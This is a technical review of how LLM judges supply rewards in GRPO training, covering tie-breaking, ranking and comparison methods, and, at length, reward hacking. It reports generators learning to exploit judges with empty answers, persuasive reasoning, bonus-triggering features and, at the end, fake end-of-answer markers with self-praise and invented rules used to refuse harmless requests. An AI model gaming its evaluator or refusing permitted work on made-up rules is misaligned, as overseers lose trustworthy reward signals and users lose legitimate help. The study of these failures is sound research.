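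The extra randomness also lets the generator try more alternatives, and *Flow-GRPO* found that reducing it made training much less efficient. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) instead keeps the deterministic sampler, which is faster, and bases its updates on distances between samples rather than step probabilities.

Other methods pass gradients through the reward model and don't need to compare a group of images. If the reward r is a smooth function of the image, the chain rule gives the effect of the generator's weights θ on it:

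∂r/∂θ = ∂r/∂image · ∂image/∂θ

Z-Reward trained a generator using the gradient of its student model's score. This gradient indicates how to change each part of the image, while GRPO has only one number per image. Normally, a judge that writes out its reasoning can't provide such a gradient, because sampling a word is a discrete choice that gradients can't pass through.

### Four outputs with a score of 7

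Suppose a judge gives four outputs, A to D, the same parsed score of 7, but their expected scores differ slightly. The table also shows a second set of expected scores, which the same judge might give if it sampled new rationales.

| Output | Parsed score | Advantage | Expected score | Advantage | Expected score, second run | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 7.1 | 0.17 | 7.2 | 1.34 |
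| B | 7 | 0 | 7.3 | 1.52 | 7.0 | −0.45 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 6.9 | −1.18 | 7.1 | 0.45 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 7.0 | −0.51 | 6.9 | −1.34 |

With parsed scores, the generator learns nothing from this group, but the first set of expected scores is fine enough to provide a learning signal. Those scores have a mean of 7.075 and a standard deviation of 0.148, so B's lead of 0.225 points over the mean becomes an advantage of 1.52.

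The signal's usefulness depends on the judge. In the second run, no score has moved by more than 0.3 points, but B's advantage has turned negative and A now has the largest advantage. If the score differences come from the judge's choice of rationale, GRPO will train on noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generators, calls this problem illusory advantage and argues that clipping or shrinking the advantages reduces it without removing it. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Without it, B's advantage would be 0.225 in the first run and 4.5 if the scores were 20 times as far apart. Close scores would cause small updates, but the size of an update would depend on how widely the judge happens to spread its scores for that prompt.

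*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies a theorem from earlier work to this problem, and the result supports the case for wider spreads. The training time needed for a given gain in average reward is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the rewards within a prompt. If the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles. The theorem covers plain maximization of the reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which offsets some of the effect but cannot help when the variance is zero.

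Even expected scores sometimes vary too little between outputs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a pointwise judge to reason and then recorded the probability it gave to a positive label, which some developers use as the reward. This probability was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%. Because of this sharpening, many outputs of different quality got nearly the same reward.

### Adding random noise

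ReDit, a method from Wei and colleagues, breaks ties by adding a small random number to each reward. The number averages zero and, in the main experiments, either lies between −0.05 and 0.05 or follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The original rewards came from simple rules, such as giving a point for a correct answer.

The table shows percent accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-7B and on geometry problems for a version that also reads images.

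| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 39.0 | 40.4 |
| GRPO | 89.1 | 48.0 | 43.1 |
| GRPO with normally distributed noise | 90.8 | 52.6 | 44.7 |

Training for 1,000 steps with noise gave better results than training for 9,000 steps without it. Other researchers had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models, so the team also tested Llama and Mistral models on GSM8K, and the noise helped them too. Noise in a range of ±0.01 did little, while a range ten times the usual one could hide the real reward and make the results worse.

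It is less clear why the method works. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the noise is tiny compared with the one-point gap between them. In a group where the rewards are otherwise equal, they differ only by the noise, which GRPO magnifies into advantages of ordinary size. Some answers then become more likely by chance. These random changes cancel out on average, and Wei and colleagues suggest that they help the generator explore and avoid stalling.

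The ReDit paper also argues that noise speeds up training by raising the variance in the theorem above. But the theorem treats the reward as a fixed function of the output, and fresh noise does not make the average reward depend more on the output. The experiments are better evidence for ReDit than this argument.

Adding noise to a judge's graded scores does little to help training. Wei and colleagues added noise to a reward model's continuous scores and found no discernible effect on training speed or the final result. Noise can break a tie between four outputs that all score 7, but it contains no information about which one is best.

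### Using only the order of the scores

Choi and colleagues' method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), keeps the order of the scores and discards the distances. The best of G outputs gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others lie at equal intervals between them:

Aᵢ = 2 − (rankᵢ − 1) · 4 / (G − 1)

In the first run of the example, B gets 2, A gets 0.67, D gets −0.67 and C gets −2. The argument for ranks is that most reward models learn from comparisons, so their scores are more reliable for ordering outputs than for measuring how far apart they are. Ranks also stop a single extreme score from dominating a group.

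Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on summarization, chat and instruction following, using Qwen3 generators with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. The same model supplied the training and validation rewards, so the validation reward is weak evidence of quality. The team therefore had GPT-5 compare outputs from GOPO-trained and GRPO-trained generators after equal amounts of training. GOPO usually won slightly more than half of the comparisons and at best about 60%. For the 8-billion-parameter chat model, GOPO's win rate ranged from 46% to 59%, depending on the training step and the sampling temperature.

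Some of the extra speed may come from larger updates. With eight outputs, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO. The generator also drifts from its starting point faster under GOPO.

Ranking does not remove noise. A gap between 7.3 and 7.1 counts as much as one between 9 and 3, and outputs of equal quality still receive advantages from −2 to 2. Parsed scores can also tie, and any ranking of four scores of 7 is arbitrary. The experiments used scalar reward models, whose scores rarely tie. A reasoning judge would have to supply expected scores or comparisons instead of parsed scores.

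### Comparing outputs instead of scoring them

*Pref-GRPO* rewards each image with its win rate against the others in its group, because two outputs of similar quality are easier to compare than to grade. Motwani and colleagues do the same for stories, for a similar reason.

This works only if the comparisons are more reliable than the scores. When four images are equally good, the judge's choices are close to random. One image may win all three of its comparisons by chance, and GRPO will reinforce it.

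Wang, Zhu and colleagues made the same change for chat answers with Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), which has two versions. In the first, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and an answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins. The order within each pair is random because judges tend to favour one position.

The judge's results can contradict each other. Suppose it compares three answers eight times per pair. The first beats the second 8–0, the second beats the third 7–1, but the third beats the first 5–3. Each answer has one win, so all three would tie. RRC accepts the clearest results first and rejects any that contradict those already accepted, so it drops the 5–3 result and ranks the answers first, second, third. Without this correction, the generator scored 0.6 points lower on AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark, with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9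 points lower with an 8-billion-parameter judge.

After the correction, the answers always form a complete ranking. With four answers, the numbers of wins are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for every prompt. This version of RRC is close to GOPO, except that its ranking comes from comparisons.

The drawback is that comparing every pair takes a lot of computation. A group of m answers has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which grows with the square of m (although Wang, Zhu and colleagues label it m log m). Eight answers need 28 comparisons, 16 need 120 and 64 need 2,016. Voting eight times on each pair multiplies these numbers by eight.

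The second version of RRC compares each of the m answers with n anchors, which are answers that a fixed reference model wrote before training. This takes m · n comparisons, which saves work in large groups. With 64 answers and eight anchors, it needs 512 comparisons instead of 2,016. But the main experiments used eight answers and eight anchors, which requires 64 comparisons instead of 28.

Another advantage of anchors is that they don't improve along with the generator, so an answer's reward changes only if the answer does. But anchors can become too easy to beat. If all eight answers beat all eight anchors, the rewards are equal and the generator learns nothing.

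The next table gives win rates, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering, with a reward model of the same size. On both benchmarks, a language model compares the generator's answers with GPT-4's.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Probability of the judge's verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
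| RRC, all pairs | 38.7 | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| RRC, anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| RRC, all pairs, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| RRC, anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

Comparing answers with anchors took less time than comparing all pairs, even though it needed more comparisons. This is possibly because the judge can compare an answer with the anchors as soon as that answer is complete, while comparing all pairs requires the rest of the group to be complete too.

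Wang, Zhu and colleagues also checked whether RRC did better only because it used more judgments. The probability method compares each answer with one other, the generator's most likely answer. They repeated that comparison until the number of judgments matched RRC's, this time with a 3-billion-parameter judge. The repeated comparisons gave a win rate on AlpacaEval2 of 32.8% with majority votes and 30.1% with averaged probabilities. RRC reached 36.4% with all pairs and 35.8% with anchors. Comparing an answer with several others seems more informative than repeating one comparison.

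### The cost of a reasoning judge

Even without comparisons, judging takes a lot of compute. Choi and colleagues trained their smallest generator for 500 steps, which required 512,000 scores. Their scalar reward model only had to read each answer, whereas a reasoning judge also has to write an assessment one token at a time. At 750 tokens each, about the length that Jin and colleagues report for an image judge, the assessments for this run would total 384 million tokens. Some judges write far more; Wang, Liu and colleagues allowed theirs up to 12,000 tokens per assessment during training.

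The generator cannot learn from a group until the judge has scored it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues reduced the delay by running eight copies of the judge on eight graphics processors while the generator's training continued. This probably explains why eight votes per anchor comparison added only 1.2 hours to training.

A judge that reasons in writing does not always produce a better generator. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes generators with 4 billion parameters trained with judges of the same size, some of which reasoned first and some of which gave only a verdict. The researchers used a gold-standard judge to rate the generators on the Elo scale. When the judges had been trained for the task, the generator peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and at 803 with the reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the higher-rated generator would win about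 71% of direct comparisons. Among judges without that training, the reasoning judge led to the higher peak. The project also found that a judge's most accurate checkpoint on fixed tests was not necessarily the best reward.

### Learning from critiques without writing them

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, use written reasoning only to train the judge. Their reward model for image editing has one shared network with two outputs. One output gives a score, and the other writes a critique. Training minimizes

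loss = 0.3 · ranking loss + 0.7 · next-token loss on the critique

The ranking loss, a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss, uses human preferences. GPT-5 wrote the 200,000 critiques, given each image's score. Learning to write critiques is meant to make the shared network represent details that matter for the score. During the generator's training, the reward model produces only the score, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary scalar model.

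Yang and colleagues varied the text that the reward model learned to write, then used each version of the model to train the image editor OmniGen2 with Flow-GRPO. Before this training, OmniGen2 scored 6.42 out of 10 on GEdit-Bench and 3.44 out of 5 on ImgEdit-Bench.

| Text in the reward model's training | Accuracy on human preferences (%) | Editor's gain, GEdit-Bench | Editor's gain, ImgEdit-Bench |
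|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Critiques of other images, assigned at random | 68.3 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Matching critiques | 85.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The randomly assigned critiques made the reward model worse than using no text, so the benefit depends on critiques that match their images. Critiques written without knowing the scores still gave an accuracy of 84.0%, so GPT-5 did not need to see them. The gains were much smaller for a stronger editor, UniRef-Image-Edit, at 0.12 and 0.08 points. The comparison does not include the same model writing its critique before scoring, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the shortcut loses.

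Z-Reward's student model saves the same computation because it is trained to reproduce the scores of a teacher model that reasons. Joint Reward Modeling doesn't need such a teacher, but it needs a critique for every training example.

### Reasoning only when uncertain

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, keep written reasoning only for harder cases. Their judge, E-GRM, first gives five quick answers. If at least four agree, it returns the answer they share. Otherwise, it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

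On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, E-GRM skipped the long reasoning in 58% of cases. The table shows the effect for a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Computation (trillion operations) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-GRM | 78.4 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Always reasons | 75.2 | 23.4 | 3.4 |
| Always reasons, no scoring model | 69.1 | 23.7 | 3.6 |

Skipping the reasoning therefore saves about a third of the computation and slightly more than a third of the time. Xue and colleagues also state larger savings of 49% and 62%, which don't match these measurements. Accuracy also improved, perhaps because long reasoning sometimes introduces mistakes into easy problems.

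These tests measured problem-solving and accuracy on fixed benchmarks, not the quality of generators trained with E-GRM. Graded scores might also need a different rule for agreement. If the quick answers for each of four stories all agree on 7, E-GRM would skip the reasoning and give all four stories the same score, although reasoning could be most useful for separating such ties.

### What model developers report

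*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how the e-commerce company Shopee trained its language model CompassMax-V3-Thinking. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs. Shopee trained it with GRPO on general preference data and 19,000 examples from online shopping, such as rewriting product titles. The judge compares two answers, A and B, and outputs A, B or a tie.

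Shopee then froze the judge and used it for prompts that had a reference answer. An output received 1 if the judge rated it at least as good as the reference, and 0 if not. Although the judge reasons, this reward is binary, so if six of eight outputs pass, each of the six gets an advantage of 0.58, whether it equals the reference or is far better.

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) at IBM trained generators to reason in short sequences of invented tokens instead of words. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as a generative reward model so that the method would also work on tasks without checkable answers. GRPO reinforced both the invented tokens and the final answers. The resulting generators used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than generators that reasoned in words, and performed about as well.

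Alibaba's Z-Image team did the reverse of Shopee, since the scores from Z-Reward's student are finely graded but come without written reasoning.

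## Which flaws of a judge get exploited in training

A generator can exploit a flaw in its judge only if it produces an output that triggers the flaw. Tests on fixed answers show which bad outputs a judge accepts, but not which of them a generator will produce.

### Empty answers that judges accept

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they noticed a judge accepting answers with no content when a training run collapsed. A generator with 7 billion parameters answered questions with known answers, and a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the reference and replied yes or no. During training, the generator's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of its answers consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all its answers.

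The team then tested ten such answers on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Some were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. Others were only the opening of a solution, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" or the word "Solution" in four languages. None answers the question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives false-positive rates in percent.

| Judge | Average | Highest for any one answer and question set |
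|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier (trained to check answers) | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined low false-positive rates with good accuracy, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the submitted answer. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On NaturalReasoning, a set of more open questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

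*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested 13 kinds of bad answer on 471 mathematics problems. These included empty symbols, random characters, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and instructions addressed to the judge. In this test, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% on average. The prompt for general-purpose judges left out the question and told them to reject nonsense, and the judges reasoned before giving a verdict. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge, so a developer has to measure it with the prompt that training will use.

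### What written reasoning changes

Zhao and colleagues also had four judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five judgments. The table compares the average false-positive rates, in percent, with those from direct yes-or-no answers. AIME is a much harder set of competition problems.

| Judge | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoning and vote | AIME, direct | AIME, reasoning and vote | All five sets, direct | All five sets, reasoning and vote |
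|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 87.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 12.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 | 95.5 | 54.0 | 38.1 | 66.8 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 | 77.9 | 82.0 | 7.9 | 76.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 | 96.7 | 89.1 | 57.4 | 80.6 | 69.4 |

Overall, reasoning with a vote lowered the rate for three judges and more than tripled it for the fourth. It did the most harm on easy problems. This would make sense if the judges were solving the problems themselves, since a judge that solves an easy problem correctly will get the same answer as the reference. But the experiment added reasoning and voting together, so it doesn't show what reasoning does on its own.

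Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning makes a judge easier to fool because a bad answer can steer the reasoning. In one of their examples, the reference answer was 0.3 and the generator's answer was a single opening brace, "{". The judge reasoned that the brace was a set containing 0.3 and that this set was equivalent to the number, so it accepted the answer. By contrast, two versions of xVerify, a judge trained to output only a verdict, accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of the bad answers. A generator trained with the larger version did not exploit it.

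Leaving out the reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the judges Zhao and colleagues tested also replied with only yes or no, and some of them accepted most of the empty answers. xVerify's training is probably at least as important.

Zhao and colleagues' own remedy was also to retrain the judge. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the result. The new judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and at most 2.9% on any question set, although none of the ten test answers was in its training data. It agreed with people about as well as before. A judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted 1.1% on average, so most of the improvement in the average came from those examples. Adding the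 fragments made more difference to the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. These results are again for fixed answers, and the team did not train a generator against the new judge to see whether it would find other flaws.

### Judges that read the answerer's reasoning

Many generators now reason before they answer, so developers must decide whether the judge should see that reasoning. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judges the same answers with and without the reasoning. The judges had no reference answer, wrote no reasoning of their own, and output only whether they were certain the answer was correct.

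The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers that judges accepted on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. (The paper reports these errors as shares of all answers, right and wrong; the table converts them.)

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With Qwen3-8B's reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 23 | 91 |
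| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 17 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 18 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 12 | 63 |

Reasoning from the small model misled the small judge but helped two of the three strong judges spot errors. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 reject 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. When the stronger model wrote the reasoning, all four judges accepted far more wrong answers.

Much of the effect seems to come from how smoothly the reasoning reads. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as the length of the Earth's orbit in days, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o then accepted 18% of all answers, right and wrong combined, down from 49%. When the same sentences were at the end, it accepted 39%.

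If the judge reads the generator's reasoning during training, the generator could learn to write more persuasive reasoning instead of better answers. Removing the reasoning before the judge sees the response, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues did for RRC, prevents this.

### Binary verdicts and graded scores

Nearly all the judges above give a binary verdict, and most compare the answer with a reference, so their false-positive rates don't transfer directly to judges that give graded scores. For example, on a scale from 0 to 9, an empty answer might get a 3 when it deserves a 0. If the other answers in its group average 6, GRPO will still make the empty answer less likely.

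With graded scores, however, training can exploit a flaw even if it doesn't turn a failing answer into a passing one. If a sentence of self-praise adds half a point, answers with that sentence tend to score above equally good answers without it, and GRPO reinforces the sentence. As in the fixed tests, text unrelated to quality can change a judge's assessment, and written reasoning does not reliably prevent this.

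Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created such a flaw on purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if it detected a chosen feature, which was either certain words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter generator in eight settings, each combining one feature with either instruction following or medical questions.

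The generator exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier if, during the first 60 steps, the feature appeared in good answers about as often as in bad ones or slightly more often. Features that were rarer in good answers took longer to exploit, probably because training for quality discouraged them. In the other two settings, the team suspects that the generator produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus. The bonus was artificial, but generators also exploit flaws that graded judges already have, including on open-ended tasks.

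### Exposure

Huang and colleagues' experiments show why a list of a judge's flaws is not enough to predict what will happen in training. The team fine-tuned a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to check mathematical answers. On answers that a rule-based checker had failed to recognize as correct, fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall, the share of correct answers it accepts, from 49% to 62%.

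The original judge and the fine-tuned judge were then each used to train a 7-billion-parameter generator. After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same generator's answers fell steeply. The generator had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters. The original judge had also accepted more than 20% of such answers in the fixed tests, but the generator trained with it never exploited this weakness.

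Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only when the generator produces it and the judge accepts it. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded responses it can expect per training step:

exposure = N · p · a

Here N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the generator's responses that show the pattern before training, and a is the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern. Lyu and colleagues predicted that a generator would exploit the pattern with the highest exposure first.

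One of their runs illustrates the calculation. Each step had 256 responses, in which two patterns competed. One was a claim that "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct. The other was a claim that certain theorems prove the answer, without naming them.

| | "Advanced algorithms" | Unnamed theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the generator's responses (p) | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Expected responses per step (256 · p) | 5.5 | 1.5 |
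| Judge's false-positive rate (a) | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The judge accepts the second pattern more often, but the first earns more than twice as many rewards per step because the generator produces it more often. In training, the generator began to exploit the first pattern at step 60 and never exploited the second.

### How Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction

The generator was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and all the problems had whole-number answers. The team studied 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues, and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them. The newest of these judges, Qwen3.6-35B from 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems but rarely accepted any other pattern. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, so the team did not train against it.

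The original generator produced one of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the generator so that every pattern appeared at every level. This made a pattern's frequency independent of how often the judges accept it.

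The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Four judges were used to train the three versions on both easy and hard problems (24 runs), and the other three judges were used on hard problems only (9 runs). Three control runs used a generator without added patterns. A hidden rule-based checker determined which answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers with that pattern rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

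Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table shows how well four quantities measured before training predicted it. The last column shows how well each quantity separates exploited patterns from the rest (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) in the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
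| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Generator's starting frequency | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's low accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate alone separates the patterns nearly as well as exposure does, because patterns that a judge never accepts are easy to rule out. Exposure adds the most to predictions of which pattern comes first when a judge accepts several. In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

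A judge's accuracy is a single number, so it cannot show which of the judge's flaws will be exploited. In Huang and colleagues' study, it also failed to show which judges were at risk. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original version on the generator's answers (97.9% against 93.3%), yet generators exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original. The difference arose because the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. The generators started out equally likely to write "{" with either judge.

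Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the number of training steps before it began was about 280 divided by the exposure, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became common. These figures depend on the training settings, and the predictions are imprecise. For the example above, the formula predicts step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153.

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten further runs before starting them. Six used generators with only two added patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The team chose pairs for which exposure gave a different prediction from either the false-positive rate or the frequency, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs. In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern, as if the developer had fixed that flaw. Predictions of which pattern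 would be exploited next were correct in three of the four runs when based on exposure and in none when based on the false-positive rate. Blocking the previously exploited pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, because the generator switched to another.

Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate is close to that pattern's own, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can overtake it if the generator still produces it. This happened in three of the six runs with two patterns, so exposure predicts which pattern is exploited first but not which one leads at the end.

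### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original generator had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

The advantage formula explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response gets the advantage

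A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The factor 7/8 appears because this version of GRPO divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance. If the judge accepts one empty answer and rejects the other seven responses, q is 1/8 and the empty answer's advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts five genuine solutions, q is 6/8 and the advantage is 0.54. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61 to 67% of responses to easy ones, so the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

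Rejections matter too. Averaged over both outcomes, a pattern's advantage is roughly

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

so it gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response. Take a pattern with a false-positive rate of 61%. If the judge accepts 21% of all responses, the pattern's average advantage is 0.98. If the judge accepts 64%, it is −0.06, and training makes the pattern slightly less likely. Correct answers thus compete with the exploit. Multiplying this average advantage by the pattern's frequency gave Lyu and colleagues a score that separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974), mainly because it ranks the harmless patterns on easy problems lower.

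For a graded judge, the same calculation would use the pattern's average score in place of a, the average score of all responses in place of q, and the standard deviation of the scores in place of the square root. Lyu and colleagues tested only binary verdicts, so this version is untested.

Results from training on programming tasks give some support to both parts of the argument. In *SimHack* (2026), sampling more responses per prompt could make exploitation start earlier, which is consistent with the generator having more chances to discover a flaw. Exploitation also started earlier when training moved from easy to hard prompts than under many other orderings, possibly because the hard prompts then come together late in training, when the generator has already discovered an exploit and few correct solutions compete with it.

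### Limits of the exposure study

All of Lyu and colleagues' results come from one small generator on one kind of mathematics problem. The 12 runs with exploitation share three starting generators, so they are not 12 independent tests. The easy and hard problems came from different sources, which could explain part of the difference between them. The team trained without a KL penalty, and adding one might have slowed exploitation.

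The most important limitation is that the patterns' starting frequencies were raised. In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than any developer would include by accident. Without these added examples, the generator exploited nothing in 300 steps. However, the larger generators of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues began giving empty answers without raised frequencies, so a pattern that is very rare at the start can still become common enough to exploit during training.

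To calculate exposure, a developer also has to know which patterns to look for. Lyu and colleagues' detectors recognize only the 14 patterns that earlier work had described. The team estimated frequencies from 4,000 responses per generator and problem set, about 5% of what a full run produces. A pattern that occurs less than about once in 1,300 responses could be missing from a sample of that size.

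## Language models trained against reasoning judges on open-ended tasks

Open-ended tasks have no answer key to check a judge against, so researchers studying reward hacking on them need another measure of quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason provide better rewards than judges that don't. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, which uses a stronger judge as a substitute for the true goal.

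### One teacher, many judges

The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, set to its highest reasoning effort. It supplied the scores used to train smaller judges and later rated the generators trained against those judges. The team chose it partly because its reasoning is visible, so a smaller judge could learn from the reasoning as well as the scores.

The gold-standard judge scored about 164,000 outputs from Tulu 3, a public preference dataset, in whole numbers from 0 to 9. Its instructions were to prioritize following the user's request precisely, then helpfulness, accuracy, detail and harmlessness. It was also instructed to treat an output as very poor if it contained material crafted to get a high score.

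The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges went through two stages of training.

1. **Distillation.** The judge learns to reproduce the gold-standard judge's reasoning and score by next-token prediction.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The judge writes its own reasoning and a score ŝ. If the gold-standard score is s\*, GRPO uses the reward

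   r = (81 − (ŝ − s\*)²) / 81

   or −1 if the judge gives no valid score.

The largest possible squared error is 81, so a valid score earns between 0 and 1. A score that is one point off earns 0.99, and one that is three points off earns 0.89. A malformed assessment is therefore penalized far more than a slightly wrong score, and the second stage mainly improved the format. After distillation alone, 5 to 10% of assessments were malformed, for instance because the judge repeated itself without stopping. Reinforcement learning cut this to less than 1%.

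Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on 738 outputs using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The largest non-reasoning judge, with 14 billion parameters, reached 87.8, up from 41.7 before training. The reasoning judges reached 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. On this test, the largest non-reasoning judge looks like a better choice than the smaller reasoning judge.

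The team then trained three generators, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps with the judges' expected scores as rewards and no KL penalty. Running a reasoning judge took 32 GPUs, as many as training the generator. Periodically, both the training judge and the gold-standard judge scored the generator's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

### Two opposite results

With non-reasoning judges, most generators eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from the judge that trained them. Their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then collapsed, as Gao and colleagues had found with scalar reward models. This rise and collapse occurred with all three generators and judges of every size.

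Generators trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got nearly perfect scores from their own judge, but this time the gold-standard judge's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. From these curves alone, reasoning appears to have prevented reward hacking.

### What the generators had learned

The steep rise came from a trick that Liu and colleagues found throughout the roughly 100 outputs they read from the Llama generator trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The generator refused a harmless request on the grounds that a platform's rules forbade it. It then added a fake end-of-answer marker, followed by a favourable assessment of the refusal, an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for, and more praise. When one user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits worth changing,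 the invented rule banned essays, including 350-word ones.

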